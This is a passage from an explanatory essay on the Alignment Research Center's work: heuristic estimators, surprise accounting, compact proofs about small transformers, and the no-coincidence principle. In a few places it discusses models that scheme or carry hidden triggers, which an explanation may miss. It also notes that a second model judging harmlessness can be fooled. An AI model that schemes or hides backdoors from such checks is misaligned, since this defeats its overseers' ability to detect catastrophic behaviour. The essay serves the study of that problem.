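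Tracking every pair takes time proportional to the square of the number of gates. Instead, π can list only the pairs worth tracking, and the estimator sets every other covariance to zero. For this circuit the list needs only three entries: x₂ with itself, A with x₂, and A with B. This list is a fully formal heuristic argument that identifies the shared input. Cumulant propagation, described in a later section, extends the method to interactions among three or more values.

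Christiano and colleagues nevertheless judged their own formalisation inadequate, because it can estimate that the average of a square is negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and π lists a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and another of 0.9 between Y and Z. Nothing in π mentions X and Z, so the estimator sets their covariance to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

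1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

The method fails to respect proofs because it can give a negative estimate for a square, which is trivially provable to be non-negative. It meets the other five conditions. On Boolean circuits, it can also estimate probabilities below 0 or above 1.

X and Z both follow Y closely, so a more sensible default for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which fixes this case by changing the estimate to 0.42. Tracking all the pairs would also work, but would make the calculation slower. The same failure occurs with higher-order interactions, however, and the researchers knew of no way to fix it there without an exponential slowdown. They could have replaced every negative estimate of a square with zero, but this would discard the information that went into the estimate, and a simple version would break linearity.

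### Cherry-picked arguments

A heuristic argument can make an estimate worse even if every step is valid. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead by selection, whereas a valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter who supplies it.

Suppose a sum has a million terms, each +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. The estimate starts at 0, and the true sum is typically within a couple of thousand of that. If an adversary then presents correct calculations of half a million terms, all +1, the estimate rises to about 500,000. It comes back down only when someone presents the negative terms.

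Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and found counterexamples to each. Adding more arguments doesn't always help, because for some infinite sums an adversary can push the estimate up or down forever. A debate between two sides can also fail. If a third of the values are +2 and the rest are −1, the side arguing for a large total gains twice as much from each calculation as the other side, so the estimate goes to infinity even though the true sum is finite. Even proven upper and lower bounds on the answer don't guarantee that the estimate converges.

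To interpret an estimate from untrusted arguments, you need to know how someone chose them, and G has no input for that. The researchers hoped this problem affected only badly behaved quantities. They wrote that if it affected quantities in general, it would call the whole project into question.

Cherry-picking can happen without a malicious person. If ARC searched for an explanation by optimising π until a model's estimated probability of catastrophe was low, the search would select arguments for lowering the estimate, whether or not they made it more accurate. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues still counted cherry-picking among the main unsolved problems. They suggested surprise accounting, the subject of the next section, as a way to penalise long, selective arguments. It would help in the search for good arguments but would not prevent bad ones from distorting the estimate.

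### Errors that nobody could have predicted

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues tried to narrow the field of acceptable estimators by adding the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which people who expect to raise an estimate after reading a report should raise it now. The paper proposes two formal versions of this principle.

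Iterated estimation requires that, whenever Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

The left side is an estimate, made from the smaller set of arguments, of what the estimate would be with the larger set. In the square-root example, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5, so the best guess at that point of what the estimate will be after the next digit should also be 90.5, even though it will turn out to be 90.

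Error orthogonality requires that, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition requires this error to be uncorrelated with any estimate of another quantity X made from the same arguments or a subset of them. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, so the estimator would not be making full use of the arguments. The condition excludes estimates of X that use further arguments, because an estimator is not at fault for errors that only those arguments could correct. For example, an estimate of the digit sum that ignores the first digit will be too low whenever that digit is high.

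Both conditions have a weakness, which is that they apply G to expressions containing G itself. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting expressions of this form and returning the required answer, without making its other estimates any more sensible. The conditions also don't help determine what G should return in simple cases, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

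The researchers therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over some distribution of problems. Their "accuracy" condition requires the error to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors over that distribution. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of the predictors, always meets this condition if someone can calculate the weights. They tested the idea on two problems.

One example was the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables with covariances σᵢⱼ, the average is σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃, with one term for each way of pairing the variables. For 20 variables, there are 654,729,075 terms. A natural heuristic argument adds up some of the terms, and it can add exponentially many at once if they have enough structure.

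It is difficult to merge two such arguments without counting terms twice. If each covers s terms and they share t of them, regression multiplies both partial sums by s/(s + t). It therefore adds the sums if the arguments share no terms and averages them if the arguments are identical. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating the overlap is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, and theorists don't expect any fast algorithm for that. The theorem applies to merges that are weighted sums, and the researchers conjecture that no other efficient merge is accurate either.

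But they also proved that random sampling can estimate the overlaps well enough for an approximately accurate merge. The running time is reasonable unless some of the arguments are nearly redundant, in which case it can become exponential. As of October 2024, they did not know whether an algorithm could avoid this.

The other problem was the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Computing it is infeasible for large matrices, but different presumptions of independence lead to different quick estimates. In this example, the estimate is 10.5 from the row totals, 12 from the column totals, and 12.5 from the total of the whole matrix.

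Linear regression can merge the three estimates accurately, but it gives the whole-matrix estimate a negative weight. It can therefore return a negative permanent for a matrix with no negative entries, such as a 3-by-3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s. A more natural merge multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-matrix one. In the small example this gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, very close to the truth, and the result is never negative when the matrix has no negative entries. But this merge fails the accuracy condition on every natural distribution that the researchers knew of. They rejected accuracy as a formalisation of their principle because it excludes the most sensible-looking estimator and depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution.

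ARC's summary, *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations*, reports that linearity and respect for proofs have held up best of all the proposed conditions. They aren't enough, because Neyman had already found an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies both but whose estimates change when it is given uninformative arguments. ARC did most of the work on the paper in 2023, and by the time it came out, ARC had largely turned to modelling the statistics of a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes. A model of the activations plays the role of G with its arguments already supplied. This approach sets aside the search for one estimator that covers all of mathematics, which seems wise given how hard it was to merge even two partial sums.

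### Do logic and statistics belong in one theory?

ARC hopes for a single formalism that includes both proofs and statistical guesses. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and left thinking that this hope was baseless. He argued that chemists and information theorists both study DNA, but that doesn't mean a theory unites the two fields. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), he explains that a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind by showing him the importance of the no-coincidence principle (examined in a later section), the idea that surprising mathematical facts have reasons.

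Vaintrob reconstructs the case using circuits with five output bits. A random function of 20 input bits has less than a 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ chance of never outputting 00000. Yet it is easy to build a small circuit with this property, for instance by fixing the last output bit at 1. When a circuit has a property this unlikely for a random function, one can look for a feature of its code that makes the property unsurprising. He identifies a heuristic argument, roughly, with a restricted family of circuits that share such a feature.

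Some of these features are statistical. If an output bit depends on only three input bits, it could be computing any of 256 functions, so it has a 1 in 256 chance of always being 0. If the last layer has more OR gates than AND gates, the outputs will tend to contain more 1s than 0s. Other features are logical. A circuit might output 0 unless it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the circuit always outputs 0, and a full explanation of its behaviour has to include that fact. Explaining why circuits have surprising properties would require both kinds of feature, which is why Vaintrob now thinks ARC has found a real subject.

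He still expects the most ambitious version to fail. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so some circuits will behave as they do for reasons that the system can't establish. Cryptography makes it possible to build a circuit whose behavior has a reason that is impossible to find without a secret key. He had also sketched an argument to David Matolcsi that, under certain assumptions, adding heuristic arguments to logic produces only ordinary logic, perhaps with extra axioms. He no longer considers this fatal, because equations in whole numbers can encode any logical sentence, and mathematicians still have useful techniques specific to such equations.

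Vaintrob calls the twin primes example largely a "red herring", at least for mathematicians. The deep theorems about gaps between primes look nothing like the simple logical and statistical pieces that ARC hopes to combine when analysing a circuit. He advised ARC to spend less effort on universal questions of logic and cryptography and more on particular systems with specific assumptions. He thought ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to show that heuristic arguments were a productive field.

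## How does surprise accounting judge an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no finished heuristic estimator, but it can still compare explanations of a network. In a June 2024 post for ARC, Jacob Hilton proposed a scoring method called surprise accounting. He wanted a standard looser than proof but stricter than whether a person finds an explanation convincing.

A proof about a network has to cover every way its parts could interact, even if most interactions are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to use the worst case for every term, which weakens the guarantee. Many true statements also depend on an absence of structure, which is hard to prove. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a range of very large numbers that should contain about 1,000 primes. Proving even that the count is between 500 and 2,000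 might require checking infeasibly many cases.

Interpretability researchers already fill such gaps with default assumptions. In one well-known image network, they traced connections from a curve-detecting neuron to a similar neuron in a later layer, and concluded that the first drives the second. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the effect. Researchers assume there isn't one until somebody points it out, which is similar to applying the presumption of independence. But an informal explanation like this doesn't measure how much of the behaviour it leaves unexplained.

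### The formula

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. Surprise accounting adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts that must hold for it to fit this particular network, not counting any that follow from the others. The other quantity measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of the two is lower. They correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so a decrease in one can be weighed directly against an increase in the other.

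### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight input bits. The top half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates: four combine the inputs in pairs, two combine the results, and one combines those. The bottom half is another tree of the same shape with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. Some wires have NOTs on them. The circuit looks random, but it seems to output TRUE for every input.

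With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could as easily have given FALSE, so the behaviour has 256 bits of surprise. Checking every input only moves those bits from the behaviour to the explanation, because each check comes out TRUE for no apparent reason and so adds one bit of surprise.

A better explanation starts with the final gate, which is an OR. This fact adds 1 bit of surprise, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so each TRUE output now has a surprise of only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

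The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. These 15 facts add 15 bits to the explanation. They make the two halves start from opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the gates were random, this correlation would roughly halve at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE would then be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which reduces the surprise of the outputs by barely more than the 15 bits added.

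The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. This adds 7 more bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. Since one half always outputs TRUE, the final OR does too.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
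|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Check every input | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR, NOTs and opposite gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full pattern is the best explanation because 23 facts about the wiring determine all 256 outputs. It is also a proof, but the best explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, Hilton would expect no explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

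### When an explanation is complete

Finding a low score doesn't rule out a lower one. Hilton could be fairly sure there wasn't one for his circuit because he had built it. He chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. A random circuit of this shape would have the full pattern with probability 1 in 2²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million, so his construction accounts for all 23 bits.

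The same comparison works more generally, because optimisation can also be measured in bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimisation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, uses this comparison to define "full understanding" of a network, which requires the total surprise to be no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

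Surprise accounting gives a way to decide whether a lookup table can explain a network that has memorised facts. If the network actually uses a general rule, an explanation based on the rule may have a lower total surprise than the table. If no explanation has a lower total, the table is good enough.

ARC has tried the count on a trained network with ten weights, which reads two numbers and reports the position of the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which a simple weighted difference of the two numbers decides the answer. The bits add up as follows:

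- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude.
- 4 bits for which of the two coefficients is larger in each of four regions.
- 22 bits for the other two regions, where the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹.

Everything else follows from these facts and adds no surprise. The resulting estimate of the error rate is almost exact, so the total surprise stays at about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the number of bits of optimisation that training applied, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but nobody measured that number.

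Going through the regions one by one would not work for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. Training can't apply more bits of optimisation than the weights can hold, so the explanation would fail the test.

### Comparison with minimum description length

Surprise accounting looks a lot like minimum description length (MDL), a rule for choosing a statistical model. Under MDL, the best model is the one that takes the fewest total bits to write down both the model and the data with its help. When a reader of the Alignment Research Center post asked about the difference, Hilton answered that the two have the same basic motivation but apply to different problems.

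For the circuit, the data would perhaps be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. MDL would then favour a circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE or, if gates are required, the circuit x₁ OR (NOT x₁). Either circuit describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why Hilton's more complicated circuit produces them. Surprise accounting keeps Hilton's circuit fixed and scores explanations of its behaviour. The distinction matters for safety because a simpler model could match a network's good behaviour in tests but leave out the part that makes the network misbehave elsewhere.

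### What comes free

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate adds only one bit of surprise. Hilton replied that he had assumed a "reference class" of circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire into a gate is as likely to have a NOT as to lack one. If the gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two bits, the same fact would have added 4 bits. The example also counts no surprise for the tree shape or for the fact that both halves use the same inputs. Hilton called the choice of class somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to formalising the method. ARC would like explanations to combine several reference classes, or even use "subjective" ones that correspond to no precise probability distribution. Hilton said a paper then in preparation would explore the problem but leave its core unresolved.

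It is also unclear how to count the surprise left in a trained network's behaviour. The circuit has 256 possible inputs, so the surprise is summed over 256 outputs. A network that takes real numbers as inputs has no finite list to sum over, so the total depends on how many test cases someone chooses to include. An estimate such as "95% accurate" also doesn't give the probability that the true figure is 95.3%, so someone has to add a margin of error before calculating the score.

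Language models learn many facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that pattern appears in its training data, for reasons that lie in American politics. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi doubts that any measure of explanation quality can tell which facts to accept without further explanation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better, but a search that rewarded this might waste effort rediscovering physics the model never learned. On the other hand, an explanation that accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact is useless for safety.

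Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data, and expects to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. ARC had previously been willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, which raised the worry that it would treat a model's honesty the same way. ARC also prefers simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Under surprise accounting, accepting that second fact as given would presumably take about as many bits as the whole model. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but Christiano says that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still takes real work and isn't ARC's main focus.

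### Can the score be gamed?

Since conclusions that follow from the explanation add no surprise, it seems possible to describe the whole circuit and calculate the rest. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 places where a NOT could go, so a complete description takes 45 bits, and all 256 outputs follow from it. This scores much better than noticing the OR gate, although it amounts to running the circuit on every input. It fails the test for completeness because 45 bits is more than the 23 bits of optimisation, but the same approach would pass for a network whose training had fixed nearly every bit of the weights.

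Surprise accounting is also harder to use when nobody knows all of the behaviour. Developers want to know whether a model will ever do something terrible, but they can't calculate the surprise of a fact they don't know. Hilton suggested starting from something that sampling supports, such as "the model does this less than once in a million inputs", finding the best explanation for it, and using that explanation to estimate the true probability. If someone knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, about 241 bits would still need explaining. The 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it would show that the circuit never outputs FALSE.

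This works because the same mechanism produces all of the circuit's outputs. A model with a hidden trigger is harder to handle, because describing the trigger adds bits to the explanation without making the sampled behaviour less surprising, so the lowest-scoring explanation may leave it out. In 2024, ARC planned to build π alongside the model, partly to account for backdoors. It would start with a generic explanation containing adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to lower its total surprise. Matolcsi's objection applies to this plan too. He does not see how a score could reliably favour explaining a model's scheming, which may be irrelevant to its performance, without also favouring explanations of countless other irrelevant details.

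### From bits to sampling

Later in 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described surprise accounting as "an informal framework with many missing details". When ARC turned to matching random sampling in 2025, Eric Neyman wrote that it had previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. This suggests that ARC had never used surprise accounting as a benchmark in practice.

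*AlgZoo*, which came out after Neyman's post, still uses surprise accounting to decide whether ARC fully understands a network. For practical purposes, though, ARC compares an estimate's mean squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC finds this standard easier to work with and generally easier to meet than full understanding, which it says it is less focused on. The comparison needs no reference class, and it counts computing time, which surprise accounting leaves out. It also changes what an explanation has to contain. In Christiano's 2026 account, π covers a network's structure, and the estimator handles the endless unstructured details by calculating for longer.

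## What do compact proofs reveal about understanding a model?

A surprise-accounting score depends on which circuits someone chooses to compare a network with. Proofs avoid that choice, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), written with funding from ARC, uses proofs to measure how well people understand a network. It turns each claimed understanding into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. A good understanding should give a short proof, with b close to the true accuracy.

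Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and returns b. The second is a handwritten argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is short and covers every network, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, without counting the time people spend studying the network.

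Two ways of proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. One returns 0 without using the network, and the other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Running it on half the inputs would certify an accuracy of about 50%. An explanation is informative if it leads to a better bound than running the network on a fraction of the inputs does with the same number of operations.

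### From brute force to circuits

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. They repeated the training with 151 random seeds, and the resulting networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Each network has a single attention head, which scores every number in the sequence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at each position. The researchers found two important circuits in the network they studied most closely. The QK circuit calculates the scores, and raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. The OV circuit copies the number that receives the most attention to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below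 about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have almost no effect. Measurements on the other networks fitted the same description.

The brute-force proof checks all 16.8 million sequences. The next proof, called cubic, replaces most of them with simpler ones. The head outputs a weighted average, so in the sequence 12, 40, 7, 30, roughly speaking, a mixture of 12 and 7 can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right on this sequence if it is right on every simpler sequence that keeps 40 as the largest number and 30 at the end, and fills the other places using 40, 30 and either 12 or 7, but not both. Examples are 12, 40, 12, 30 and 7, 40, 7, 30. The proof therefore considers only three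 numbers at a time, whatever the length of the sequence. It also assumes the worst possible order.

The sub-cubic proof doesn't check the third number separately. Since the network pays more attention to larger numbers, the proof groups all the numbers that are well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. If the network might fail on any sequence in a group, the proof counts the whole group as wrong.

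This proof also has to find the lowest possible value of a sum without checking all the combinations, which can make the bound needlessly loose. Suppose the sum is y + (−y), where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each term separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because y takes a different value in each term. The researchers reduced this error by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising. This "mean+diff trick" doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

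The last two proofs in the table use more of the QK circuit's structure. Its scores form a 64-by-64 matrix that is close to a single pattern, in which the scores in every row rise with the size of the number. The proofs calculate this pattern exactly and bound the remainder.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
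| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with the trick | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Simplified QK circuit | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Simplified QK circuit, without multiplying out its matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, and the operation counts are rounded. The first step brings by far the largest saving and takes surprisingly little understanding. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that it requires only knowing that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. The last two proofs don't save any operations overall, because the OV circuit still takes as long to check as before.

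The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and reused them on networks that pick the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computing as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Do better explanations give better proofs?

Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions, roughly the number of values it has to look up one by one because the interpretation doesn't predict them. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. This is partly to be expected, since looking up more values takes more operations.

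The individual cases are more convincing. The OV circuit was the part the researchers couldn't shorten much, and they also didn't understand how it copies 64 different numbers through a space with only 32 dimensions. They also learned from a short proof that the direct path's effect depends little on the last number, because the bound hardly changed when they replaced that effect with its average over all possible last numbers.

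More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Among proofs of the same length that treat the QK circuit as a single pattern, certified accuracy was higher for networks whose circuit was closer to a single pattern. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in certified accuracy between networks. All of these networks solve the same toy task in much the same way, so the result is suggestive at most.

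Across all the strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. The researchers attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of a network usually leaves something out. A fair comparison of two explanations therefore has to hold either the length or the bound fixed.

Gross designed the compact-proof method partly because other tests are easy to game. Causal scrubbing, for example, randomises the parts of a network that are irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. An explanation that lists the whole network as relevant passes perfectly. Measuring the explanation's length as well doesn't fully solve this, because a short description such as "it computes the maximum", like one chosen by minimum description length, may not be connected to the actual weights. A compact proof has to make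 that connection. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes a framework for judging interpretability research, also values the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity directly, whatever technique produced the explanation.

By this standard, most interpretability research does badly. Gross told Filan that existing explanations improve only a little on brute force, although he thought the field was doing a decent job of discovering meaningful structure. A proof also has to rule out interference from the rest of the network, such as the anti-curve detector, and he said researchers spend little time on this.

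### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The QK circuit's table of scores is the product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the strongest patterns from all four, the remainder looked random. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. The scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is too weak to give the smaller number the higher score.

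The proof has to establish a limit on the noise without multiplying the four matrices together, because its purpose is to avoid that computation. One method is to multiply the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch a vector. These are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which gives about 30, and comparing two scores adds a factor of √2, which raises the limit to about 43. The actual product of the matrices stretches a vector by at most 7.6. It could reach 30 only if each matrix turned the direction it stretches most into the direction the next one stretches most, and these directions rarely line up in matrices that look random.

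The best of the other methods gave a limit of 5.7. A faster method, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gave 97, and another fast one gave 2,732. A limit of 97 can't rule out noise large enough to hide the difference between numbers 13 apart. Using it in place of 5.7 reduced the certified accuracy of the same network from 63.5% to 29.3%.

A heuristic argument could assume the directions are unrelated and estimate the typical size of the noise. Suppose 100 errors are each +0.1 or −0.1. A proof that uses no other information about them must allow for a total of 10, but if they are independent, the total is typically about 1. Gross and colleagues suspected there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't build up. They suggested replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees, and cited the 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and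 Xu. Gross's personal view, which he said was not ARC's, is that one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and use heuristic or sampling-based estimates for the rest.

The presumption is risky if the apparent noise contains structure that nobody has found. Filan said in the interview that assuming random entries would be a bad idea if someone had chosen the weights adversarially. He proposed computing a random sample of the product's entries instead. Gross liked this idea but had not worked out how to combine the results when several paths through a network share the same matrices. The errors in those results might not be independent, so sampling doesn't remove the need for a theory of when to presume independence.

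### Groups and modular addition

The first follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), tested competing explanations of networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had studied these networks and reached different conclusions about how they work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an explanation that brings their accounts closer together.

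To test it, they wrote a verifier that receives the weights θ, the group G and a string π encoding the explanation. The verifier must never return more than the network's true accuracy, even if π is false. It works as follows:

1. Use π to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
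3. Find a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pair as correct if the margin from step 2 is large enough to absorb that difference.

For the group of 120 rearrangements, the verifier ran three times faster than brute force and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers couldn't use the earlier explanations alone to get a useful bound with less computing than brute force. This is the best evidence so far that proofs can distinguish between explanations that both seemed convincing, though a cleverer proof might have got a better bound from the earlier ones. Building the idealised network and calculating its margins takes very little computing. According to Gross, essentially all of the proof is devoted to bounding the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

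The 2024 proofs for the largest-number task covered only attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a ReLU layer, which is harder to compress. Successive matrices generally can't be multiplied into one when there is a ReLU between them, so the description has to include every matrix.

They studied transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but had only confirmed what happens in between by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and with enough neurons the sum approaches

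∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The weights fit this account closely: the angle φ at which each neuron reads its input is almost exactly half the corresponding angle in its output, as the formula requires.

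The researchers used the formula to bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of inputs. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the layer's number of weights. They confirmed their interpretation on another 150 transformers. The bounds are informative but loose. Gross told Filan that the rectangles approximate the integral better than the proof can show, because overestimates cancel underestimates and nobody understands why they cancel so well. As with the QK circuit, the proof was loose where the researchers didn't fully understand the model.

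### How far have compact proofs scaled?

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations at many layers as combinations of a few features from a shared list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

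The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If the crosscoder's error at one layer is at most ε, and the next layer can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most K, then the error at the next layer is at most

Kε + the new error introduced there.

The factors multiply, so if each of 12 layers could double an error, the limit on an error present at the start would grow 4,096-fold. In tests on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the model as a whole.

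Part of the new error comes from features that interact. To limit the computation, the proof counts all but the strongest feature at each neuron as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total on average. Penalising the others during training raises this to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. In the model's second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty keeps 63% of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remains, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. A stronger penalty concentrates the computation further, but the full crosscoder then reproduces the layer's effect only half as well.

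This fits what Gross told Filan in 2025. He didn't expect useful compact proofs about deployed frontier models, except perhaps ones that save a little work by merging nearly identical inputs, such as the same word with different capitalisation. He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to retrain a model to make such proofs possible, which might be worthwhile where the stakes are very high. He was already advising projects that try to suppress the noise through further training.

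A proof of average accuracy would not show that a model is safe. Gross said that these proofs can easily give more weight to dangerous cases because they already divide the inputs into cases, though the bounds may become much worse. He also suggested proving that a second model would judge the first one's outputs harmless over a very broad range of inputs. This is close to the catastrophe detector in Neyman's scheme, and has the same weakness if the second model can be fooled. Gross hoped that a short enough proof would show why the outputs pass, so that people could judge whether the reason was good.

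His main advice to interpretability researchers was to explain the whole network on the whole dataset, because explaining a small piece often takes about as much computation as running it. The Alignment Research Center expects high-quality explanations of everything to be too hard to find, and would concentrate on behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. A worst-case proof makes this selective approach difficult, because it has no default guess for the parts nobody has explained.

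## Does every outrageous coincidence in a computation have a reason?

Compact proofs become loose where a network's errors cancel for no reason that anyone can find. A heuristic argument uses a default guess in those places, which is safe only if networks never do something wildly unlikely without a reason that someone could point out. ARC's confidence in this comes from pure mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) proposed a "no-coincidence principle", according to which every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

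Mathematicians widely believe, for example, that the ten digits occur equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. Gowers argues that if some digit were too common, there would have to be a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and no such bias has appeared.

The number e^(π√163) is very close to a whole number, and mathematicians know the reason for this coincidence. It equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925..., so someone who calculated only twelve decimal places could reasonably take it for a whole number. It is also the sum of a series that begins with the whole number 640,320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms, which explains why the run of nines occurs and why it ends.

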